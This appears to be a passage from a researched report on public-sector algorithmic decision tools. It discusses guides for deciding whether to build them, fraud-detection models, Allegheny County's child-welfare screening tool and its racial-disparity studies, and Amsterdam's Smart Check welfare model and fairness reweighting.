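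Some of the questions are weaker. Kawakami and colleagues wanted to avoid yes-or-no questions to keep the exercise from becoming a compliance form, but many of the 132 can be answered that way. One question, about whether the tool serves the agency's aims or the community's, appears three times in almost identical words. Several governance questions concern whether leaders like the tool and whether middle managers support it. The answers would help a team get a tool accepted, but they would be little help in judging whether it is a good idea.

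The researchers suggest that an agency appoint a facilitator, who picks the topics and invites people to a workshop. The guidebook's 52 questions are too many to discuss in one meeting, so it marks 19 of the questions on goals as the ones to start with. After the workshop, the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up work and the main arguments against it. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments at public meetings and online.

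The researchers originally required everyone to agree before a project could move on. Participants told them this was impractical because colleagues in different jobs hold different values, so the report now records disagreements instead. The report only makes recommendations, so the same people still make the decision.

### What could keep agencies from using it

Participants expected frontline workers to be too busy to attend the workshops. One worker wanted attendance to be compulsory, because volunteers would be unrepresentative and staff from marginalised backgrounds might go unheard. The same worker said that many social workers avoid confrontation and would find it daunting to raise concerns in front of managers, and suggested letting frontline staff meet alone first and put their concerns in writing.

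Agencies that already had a development process would use the questions only to supplement it, and would return to them as a project changed. Agencies that had not started building anything wanted a resource that any employee could use informally, without a workshop.

Advocates were wary for another reason, saying that agencies tend to consult communities and never report back. They also wanted people to be paid for their time. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that the current version is designed for conversations among agency staff, even though they advise including community members in discussions of goals and law.

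The questions may also reach the wrong people. One participant's leaders had asked for a model to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The team tried to talk them out of it, because the model would produce many false positives and an investigation is highly intrusive. The developers already understood the problem but had no way to make their leaders listen.

### AI Mismatches and a benefit-fraud example

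*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) focuses on one reason not to build a model: it cannot be good enough for the job. A mismatch is a gap between how well a task needs a model to perform and how well the model realistically can. For example, automatic transcription with a few mistakes is fine for voicemail but unacceptable for a court record. Performance here means how well the model helps someone do a task, so a model that predicts accurately still performs badly if caseworkers have no use for its predictions.

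The researchers collected 774 cases: 261 in which a system caused harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They identified seven factors that made harm likely and turned each into a three-by-three grid, with the most dangerous squares in red.

| Grid | What a team compares |
|---|---|
| Required performance | The performance the model is likely to reach, and the minimum the task needs |
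| Disparate performance | The expected gap in performance between groups, and how important it is to avoid one |
| Cost of errors | The model's likely performance, and how serious its mistakes would be |
| Data quality | The quality of the data, and how well the task tolerates poor data |
| Model unobservables | How important the missing information is, and how much its absence would hurt performance |
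| Expectation of errors | How often users expect mistakes, and how many they can tolerate |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easy mistakes are to spot, and how much work it takes to fix them |

A team first writes down the task, the inference the model would make and the data it would use. The team then places the idea on the top three grids, and turns to the other four when it is unsure where the idea belongs. If the idea lands in a red square, the team looks for a change that would move it out.

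Saxena and colleagues apply the grids to two fraud-detection products from Thomson Reuters. By their account, banks and retailers use CLEAR to check financial transactions and hold suspicious ones until a person reviews them. Benefit agencies use Fraud Detect, which combines administrative records with social media, credit reports and housing records, and denies or suspends applications that look fraudulent.

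Transaction data are fairly clean, so CLEAR will probably perform moderately well. The data behind Fraud Detect are worse, because agencies keep separate and sometimes contradictory records that describe their own work better than a client's life. The records also leave out facts an official would consider, such as a recent change in circumstances or efforts to find work. Fraud Detect is therefore unlikely to do better than CLEAR.

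Fraud Detect needs to perform much better than CLEAR, because a wrongly stopped benefit can leave a family without income, while a wrongly held card payment is a nuisance that a reviewer can clear up. On the required performance grid, CLEAR needs moderate performance and can reach it, but Fraud Detect needs excellent performance and cannot reach it. Fraud Detect also gets a red square for the cost of errors because its mistakes are frequent and serious. It does badly on disparate performance as well, because demographic groups use benefits at very different rates and wrongful denials harm poor and minority claimants most.

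The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical fraud model from the first section, which wrongly flagged 170 of 1,700 valid claims. If a flag stops payment, 170 honest claimants lose their income. If an official only phones the claimant while payments continue, the same error rate might be tolerable. An agency can therefore sometimes move out of a red square by changing what happens after a flag, without improving the model.

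According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the state stopped payment on 1.1 million suspicious claims, and about 600,000 of those later proved legitimate. Fraud Detect's precision was therefore 45% at best, which is very poor for a tool that can cut off someone's income. Saxena and colleagues cite Fraud Detect as evidence of harm but misstate the figures. They write that it denied more than half of legitimate claims and left about 600,000 people without essential services, when more than half of the stopped claims were legitimate.

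The example shows how to use the grids but is weak evidence that they can predict failure, because the researchers already knew how both products had fared when they placed them on the grids. The grids have no numerical thresholds, so a team that wanted to build Fraud Detect could call its data "moderate" and its errors "mild". Saxena and colleagues left the squares loosely defined on purpose, because they thought precise definitions would stop teams from judging risk in their own setting. A fair test would have people place past successes and failures on the grids without knowing the outcomes, and then check whether the failures landed in the red squares.

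### Approval of a guide and changes in decisions

Researchers usually test whether people can use guides like these, which doesn't show whether the guides change what agencies do. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that evaluations mostly measured usability, and that only four of the publications it reviewed directly discussed whether a tool was effective.

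The evidence for the Situate AI Guidebook is relatively weak. Participants helped write the questions and said they were important, but none used the finished guidebook to decide on a real proposal. The four agencies planned pilots. The researchers describe the guidebook as a work in progress on the project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook*, and list no results there. No published pilot of either guide is known, and no agency is known to have dropped or reshaped a project because of either guide. In a simple pilot, officials could record before and after the workshop whether they wanted to go ahead with a proposal, and the researchers could check a year later what the agency had done.

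The closest thing to a test is *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which tried out a simpler method than AI Mismatches and shares some of its researchers. Fifteen professionals in four teams imagined working for an educational technology company and judged six ideas. Each person answered 15 questions about an idea's value, feasibility, costs and possible harms, and the team then placed it on a grid of risk against benefit. All four teams put the same two ideas in the high-risk, low-benefit corner. One would grade teachers, and the other would watch pupils' faces and eye movements for signs of cheating.

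That agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately included risky ideas, and no team judged them without the rating sheets. Any sensible group might have rejected the same two without the sheets. The participants also doubted that such choices would last. Those who helped choose projects at work said board members or investors often overrode the final decision in favour of more ambitious ideas.

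*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found 91 abandoned systems in a database of AI incidents. Of these, 77 had already been in use, and only about 5% were abandoned as proposals. The database collects public controversies, so it misses projects that organisations quietly cancelled. To find some of those, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, most of whom reported no formal process for deciding whether to build.

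The reasons for stopping projects differed between the two sources. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 public cases but only three of the 17 survey cases, while difficulties with data, models or evaluation played a part in 14 of the 17. Five of the survey cases were projects that had not stopped but that the respondent thought should have. The survey sample is small and includes companies as well as public bodies, but it suggests that asking the guidebook's questions about data and upkeep may stop more bad projects than asking its questions about fairness.

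A decision to abandon a project may not last. Some respondents said their organisation would return to the idea when it had more time or staff, and others had found it cheaper to buy a similar system. Chappidi and Singh point out that stopping can also be a mistake if the system would have helped people. The number of cancelled projects would therefore be a poor measure of whether a guide works.

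### The problem of authority

Both guides are voluntary. An agency can ignore the questions, or hold a workshop after its director has chosen a supplier and use the report as proof of careful deliberation. The guidebook's flexibility makes this easier, because the facilitator picks the topics and the people, and attendees can replace the recommended questions with others. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, recommends helping staff argue their case to leaders and treating ethics as a matter for collective action. Neither guide does much to help an analyst whose director has already decided.

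Kawakami and colleagues accept much of this, citing earlier research showing that organisations misuse such toolkits or leave them unused. Their first answer is co-design, since a guide that fits an agency's routines is easier to adopt. This does more to prevent neglect than misuse. They also say that responsible use may need pressure from governing bodies, and note that the United States does not require agencies to document early deliberation. In the meantime, they plan to link the questions to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary.

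The strongest safeguard in the design is the published report with its counter-arguments, because a journalist or council member could use it to question the agency. But the agency itself decides whether to publish it. An agency has less freedom to skip an assessment that the law or a ministry requires, as with some of the Dutch and Canadian ones, though it can still complete the form after it has made its decision.

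## Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016 to help staff in its Department of Human Services decide which reports about children to investigate. The county commissioned reviews of the tool without a law requiring them. It has also shared its data with outside researchers and let some of them watch staff at work, so there is better evidence on the AFST than on most government algorithms.

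### What the score predicts and who sees it

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse. Counties can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect, such as poor physical care or a parent's drug use. A call screener recommends whether to send such a report to an investigator ("screen it in") or close it, and a supervisor decides. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that 85% of the reports they studied were discretionary.

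Before 2016, screeners could search the county's records on a family but had little guidance on using them, and they almost never learned what happened to the children afterwards. In a review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The model's scores define low and high risk here, so these decisions were mistakes only if the scores are accurate.

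Screeners still take the call and check the records, then run the AFST. It uses county data about everyone named in the report, including earlier referrals, jail and court records, juvenile probation, mental-health and addiction treatment, and birth records. Race is not an input. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, choosing from about 800 variables.

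For each child, the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It then converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, where each point covers about 5% of the children in the data used to test the model. A score of 20 therefore places a child in the top 5% by estimated risk, and fewer than half of the children with that score are later removed. The screener sees only one result for the household, based on the highest score among its children.

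For some households, the screener sees a label instead of a score. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the system applies a "high-risk protocol" and sets the decision to investigate unless a supervisor overrides it. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the system recommends closing the report. In all other cases, staff decide freely. The tool therefore restricts staff discretion, which ADMAPS tries to protect, most when scores are high. Investigators never see the score, so it can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

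### The reviews and what they changed

Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley wrote an ethical analysis of the tool before its launch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page on the project, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that they found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. They also noted that people may have no way to keep their records out of the tool. Their approval relied on its accuracy on historical data, since no screener had yet used it on a live call.

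The department published this analysis in *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019), along with its written response, a description of the method and two commissioned evaluations. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) examined how the department introduced the tool and how staff reacted. In the other evaluation, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University measured the tool's effects on decisions.

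The county also lists community engagement among the steps it took before launch. In 2022, Logan Stapleton and colleagues still heard mostly negative responses in seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and non-profit managers. Some said the money would do more good if the county gave it to families, and they wanted families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. In its 2024 review, the department replied that these concerns "did not appear justified", partly because the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps.

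The tool's design did change, but the formal reviews do not appear to be the reason. The first version contained a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county closed the case. The department dropped it in a rebuild in November 2018, five months before publishing the Stanford evaluation. It says it did so because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. It attributes later protocol changes to its leaders, staff suggestions and its own data analysis. Some variables about public benefits, which critics disliked, were removed because the data format had changed.

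Research that the county did not commission influenced its plans more visibly. In 2022, Anna Kawakami, who later led the work on the Situate AI Guidebook, and her colleagues found that screeners did not know which data the tool used. Some screeners re-ran it with slightly altered details to see what changed the score. After summarising these findings, the department promised a training module and feedback for screeners on their overrides. It also said it might replace the single score with several, as the first ADMAPS guideline recommends.

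### What workers' overrides did to the racial gap

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but over half of its referrals involve a Black child. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether staff reduced or increased this disparity when they disagreed with the AFST. It compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with the decisions that would have resulted from using the AFST alone, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. The table gives the selection rates, with the county's earlier decisions for reference.

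| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |

Staff investigated 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than they would have by following the tool alone. At the time, the system marked the highest-scoring reports as mandatory investigations, but supervisors could overrule it and closed the reports on 21% of the children concerned.

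The figures in the hypothetical row depend on the cut-off score. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the screen labelled scores at that level high-risk and because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff actually opened. They acknowledge that 15 produces the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, but the gap was smaller under staff decisions at every cut-off in that range. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so comparing the first two rows is more practical. Between them, the gap narrowed by only 2.3 points, while the county investigated a larger share of both groups.

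To find out why staff disagreed with the tool, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Nine of the 13 said it scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they did not. In one case the AFST gave a family a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. Five caseworkers also said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals but whose dentist had not reported the family.

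These explanations are plausible but came three years after the decisions, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed staff the figures on racial gaps before asking how they kept decisions fair, which may have encouraged staff to see their overrides as corrections.

A technical fault produced better evidence that staff use their own judgment. In its first year and a half, the tool showed some screeners wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that these screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones on the screen.

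Staff may ignore a score that comes without a default. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

### Racial gaps after adoption

The first Stanford evaluation, which covered the tool's first 17 months, found that decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions to close reports may have become less accurate. According to Cheng and colleagues, it also found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a blog post, says the same evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups. The evaluators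 could have missed real effects because the period was so short.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used far more data, covering 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared the gap between referrals involving Black and white children before and after the launch. This comparison isolates the tool's effect only if the gap would otherwise have followed the same trend. For removals, they added a control group of abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Anything else that narrowed the racial gap across the whole system should have narrowed it among those reports too.

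| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all discretionary referrals | 10.9 points | 3.3 points (31%) |
| Investigation, comparing referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points (48%) |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points (65%) |
| Removal within three months, against the control group | 3.5 points | 1.7 points (48%) |

The gap narrowed most where the high-risk protocol applies, which suggests that the protocol's default had more effect than the risk score. Across all referrals, the gap fell in the year of the launch and then partly returned, but among high-risk referrals it stayed lower. The result for removals is less certain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

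A smaller gap could mean that the county investigated fewer Black families or more white ones, and the answer depends on the starting year. In Cheng and colleagues' data, which begin in 2015, the investigation rate rose for both groups, but more for white families. In the simplest comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which begins in 2010, the white rate barely changed and the Black rate fell by about four points. A fall in the Black rate would matter more to Black parents, but part of it may predate the tool.

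Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether the county had reached more equal treatment by making worse decisions. The share of referrals in which screeners closed the report but the child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care became less common overall but more common among high-scoring families. Black children were still about 6 to 7 points more likely to be investigated than white children with the same estimated risk of maltreatment.

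Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county hired them to build the AFST and that they still work with it. Their study has a sound control group and appeared in a refereed journal, so this doesn't invalidate it, but an independent team should repeat it. The county's 2024 review quotes larger effects from a 2023 draft of the same study. For high-risk referrals, the gap in investigations shrank by 83% in the draft and 65% in the published version. For removals, the draft's figure was 73%, but it counted only families the county had investigated, while the published figure of 48% covers all referrals.

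The second Stanford evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports that the tool and related policy changes eliminated 32% of the racial gap in investigations, 92% of the gap in cases opened for services and all of the gap in removals. Only the 92% figure is marked as statistically significant. Case openings fell by 20% after discretionary investigations, but they also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, so the county accepts that other policies probably caused most of the 20% fall. About 12 of the later period's 17 months were during the Covid-19 pandemic.

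On the four-level scale, there is good evidence that Allegheny's tool changed staff decisions and weaker evidence that it changed outcomes for families. None of these studies measures the effect of the reviews, because the county never ran the tool without them.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial can rule out explanations that before-and-after studies cannot. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one from Larimer County, Colorado, which uses a model similar to Allegheny's. The trial randomised whether staff could see the score when screening reports, across 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower when staff could see it. Access to the score also reduced investigations of low-risk Black children and halved the racial gap in investigations.

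The Larimer result is the best evidence that such a tool can protect children, because hospitals record injuries independently of the child-protection agency's decisions. But it cannot confirm Allegheny's results on race. Black children make up half of Allegheny's referrals but only 4% of the children involved with Larimer's agency, which would be fewer than 200 of the 4,681 cases. Larimer's staff also saw the score only as information, while much of Allegheny's improvement came from the high-risk default. The racial gap narrowed among low-risk children in Larimer but among high-risk children in Allegheny, so the tools probably narrowed it in different ways.

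*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors saw a score during investigations, the stage after screening. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer children were reported again. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

### Policy choices inside the model

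The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group obtained the county's data and the weights of the model in use in 2021. They argue in *The Devil is in the Details* that the developers made policy decisions and presented them as technical ones. In their 2017 report, for instance, the developers called the threshold for choosing variables "rather arbitrary".

The household score, which shows screeners only the highest score of any child in the home, is the auditors' most convincing example. They imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5, near the bottom of the scale, and whose siblings score 10 and 18. The screener sees a high-risk family because of the 18. Individual children's scores are distributed similarly for Black and non-Black families, but the household rule labelled 33% of Black households high-risk and 20% of the others. The difference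 remained when the auditors compared households of the same size. The county already had a policy of assessing every child in a home, but that policy didn't require it to show only the highest score.

The auditors also object to variables that record whether someone has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits. Parents cannot change this history, and HRDAG (2023) quotes the team's conclusion that the variables cast "permanent suspicion" on families. The jail variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of other households.

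To see whether the model needed these variables, the auditors retrained it without them and compared the area under the curve. This is the probability that the model ranks a child whom a judge later removed above a child who stayed at home, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The area fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have left the variables out with almost no loss of accuracy. But this would not have closed the racial gap in recommended investigations. Among reports naming five or more people, the gap was 17.4 points with the variables and 15.6 without them. The objection is therefore stronger as an argument for letting parents escape their past than as an explanation of the disparity.

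The department did not respond when the auditors asked for comment in January and February 2023, and its 2024 review of the research does not discuss the audit. It has defended the tool elsewhere. An official FAQ says that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them. Erin Dalton, the department's director, told StateScoop that the data "of course has biases in it" but that the tools still make workers' decisions less biased than instinct alone. In NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, she argues that no one should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with very poor information.

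The county compares the AFST with the screeners who worked without it, while the ACLU compares it with other versions the county could have built. The published studies mostly support the county's claim that the gap shrank, and the ACLU shows that some of the other versions would have been fairer to families with little downside. The county could accept both findings and change the model.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

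The AFST predicts whether a child will be removed from home, because no database reliably records whether a child is in danger. Removal is therefore a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for danger, and the dispute over using it affects nearly every figure above.

Officials remove a child only if someone reports the family, the county investigates, a caseworker concludes that the child is unsafe and a judge agrees. A child whom nobody reports can suffer badly and still count as safe. If two children are in equal danger but schools and clinics report one of their families more readily, the model will learn to rate that child as higher risk. Parents who pay for private therapy or drug treatment do not appear in the county's data, a related gap that the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes in WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021).

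The officials' decisions may also be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny's past removals were similarly biased, the model would have learned that bias. The ACLU adds that the tool now influences which families the county investigates and therefore which removals appear in future training data.

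The county argues that a removal is a more serious signal than another phone call because it needs a court order. Rittenhouse and colleagues admit that judges and caseworkers sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. That is reasonable because investigators don't see the score. This supports comparisons over time, but it does not show that a Black child and a white child with the same score are in equal danger.

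The developers also tested the score against hospital injury records, which don't depend on the county's decisions. In 2020, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues calculated scores for 83,311 referrals made before the launch, involving 47,305 children, and matched them to these records. Children with higher scores had more hospital visits for injuries, so the score does reflect some real danger. Injuries are still only a partial check on a tool for neglect reports, because a child who is left alone or underfed may never go to a hospital with an injury.

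The county has become less careful in describing what the score predicts. An older version of its web page said that the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". The current version says it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is what the county hopes the score measures.

### The tool in 2026

In October 2026, ten years after the AFST's launch, the county's web page still described the tool as in use and as producing a single risk score. The department now advises other agencies on whether to adopt similar models. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have used them. Oregon stopped using its own screening algorithm, and California's state government abandoned a planned one partly because of concerns about race.

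The department also promised in 2024 to develop evaluations of the tool's effect on child safety. Both Stanford evaluations had relied on the agency's own records of reports, cases and removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues are now studying children who score close to the threshold for the high-risk protocol. Families just above and just below the threshold should be similar, but the county investigates more of those above it, so comparing the two groups could show whether an investigation helps the child.

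## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Most of what Allegheny County knows about its tool and racial gaps comes from studies done after the launch. Amsterdam tried to deal with bias before launching its own model. Starting in 2019, the city developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. It tested the model for bias, corrected it, ran it on real applicants for a few months in 2023 and then abandoned it.

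Outsiders know a lot about the project because the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, when it asked for them in January 2023. Lighthouse worked with the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and MIT Technology Review, which published Guo and Geiger's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### Rotterdam's model and earlier Dutch scandals

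Rotterdam had hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a model that scored welfare recipients' risk of fraud. Accenture trained it on known fraud cases, using 315 variables. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists language-course enrolment, neighbourhood, and several facts about motherhood and past partners among them. When Lighthouse Reports tested the model on different profiles, a non-Dutch mother who was short of money scored among the riskiest, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

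That investigation appeared in March 2023, about four years after Amsterdam started work on Smart Check, so it did not prompt the project. Van Schie and colleagues write that Rotterdam dropped its model after the investigation, but their own table lists the model as in use only until 2021.

The national childcare benefits scandal was another warning for Amsterdam. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam itself had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

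### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who used to be a fraud investigator, told Guo and Geiger that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that find a real problem. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

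Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which covers serious mistakes as well as fraud. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates how much each piece of information contributes to the score and adds up the contributions. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for instance, had raised the score. The model used 15 data points, including earlier benefit applications, assets and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

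The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which were weak training data. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, and any prejudice among past investigators would have affected the labels. The files were also unrepresentative of the people the model would score. More than half carried the label, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only around 7% of people on welfare.

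When Smart Check flagged a case, an employee went through a six-question checklist, partly to guard against simply trusting the score, and chose whether to pass the case to an enforcement specialist. A third employee decided on the benefit. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, a legal analysis of risk profiling, concludes that this room for judgment probably kept Smart Check outside the EU's ban on decisions based solely on profiling. Çapkurt is vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that approved the project.

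The other approvals came from the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The city also completed a privacy assessment and the Dutch fundamental rights assessment for algorithms, and described the model in a public register. The application form included a notice about Smart Check and an option to opt out. Nobody opted out, possibly because applicants were content or because few of them noticed.

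### The fairness measure the city chose

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It therefore compared groups by what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number only by people whose applications were sound. In the two-group example in the first section, the false positive rate is 10% for both groups, but the false positive share is 8% in group A and 9% in group B, because a larger share of group B's applications are sound.

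Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the original model. The last row below follows arithmetically from the others.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Investigation-worthy applications missed | 56% | 41% |

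Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on precision. The city considered precision but rejected it for putting too much weight on the model's efficiency and too little on its effect on vulnerable groups.

An agency can calculate the false positive share by checking only the people it flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires checking people it didn't flag. But the share doesn't measure whose problem applications the model misses. The original model missed more than half of the problem applications from Dutch people and about two in five of those from non-Dutch people. A city could therefore equalise wrongful flags between groups and still catch migrants' mistakes more often than other people's.

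The city did not check whether the model treated parents differently, and it did not correct for combinations such as women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### Correcting the model by reweighting

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

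The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before adopting a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

The developers believed the city would cancel the project if they couldn't fix the model, so they turned to reweighting, which leaves the training files unchanged but makes some count more than others. Lighthouse Reports describes which files gained or lost weight but gives no formula. The pattern matches a well-known method by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, and the invented example below uses their formula.

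For example, 1,000 past files might include 600 from people with a Western nationality and 400 from people with a non-Western one. If investigators labelled 240 of the Western files (40%) and 260 of the non-Western files (65%) investigation-worthy, 50% of all the files would have that label. If the label were unrelated to nationality, 50% of each group would have it. Each file's weight is the number of files that would then share its nationality group and label, divided by the number that actually do.

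| Type of file | Actual number | Number if unrelated to nationality | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, sound | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, sound | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

The developers then retrain the model, penalizing each mistake by the file's weight. The penalty for wrongly flagging a sound non-Western file rises from 1 to 1.43, while the penalty for missing a problem in one falls to 0.77. If people with non-Western nationalities tend to have more past addresses, the original model would learn to treat several addresses as suspicious, partly because they correlate with nationality. Reweighting the files reduces this effect, so the applicant's score falls even though nationality is not an input to the model.

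Whether reweighting helps depends on why the labels differed between groups. If investigators had been harder on migrants, reweighting removes some of the effect of their prejudice. If the groups really did differ in how often they made mistakes, reweighting trains the model on a false pattern. Equalising the labels in old files also doesn't guarantee equal false positive shares among new applicants.

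The correction almost eliminated the gap by nationality on the 2021–22 applications, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct the other gaps. Full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared worse after the correction, and precision became less balanced between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

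An agency can equalise the false positive share, precision and selection rate all at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. In the first section's example, the agency would have to flag 90 irregular and 60 sound claims in each group, which would catch 90 of the 100 irregular claims in group B but only 90 of the 200 in group A. Correcting one measure can therefore worsen some of the others, but not necessarily all of them.

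### The live pilot

In spring 2023 Amsterdam began using the corrected model, Smart Check, on new applications. The city reports that the pilot ran from April to August and that the model flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications it scored, about one in four. The model was still biased, but in the opposite direction from before the correction.

| Stage | Nationality: who was wrongly flagged more | Gender: who was wrongly flagged more |
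|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, 2021–22 applications | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

Nobody has established why the reversal happened. Reweighting corrected a pattern in old investigation files, and it could have overcorrected if the people who applied in 2023 differed from the earlier applicants. The threshold was probably also too low, because the developers had trained the model on files in which problems were far more common than in real life. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have cut the number of mistaken flags, but it does not think the low threshold explains the reversal.

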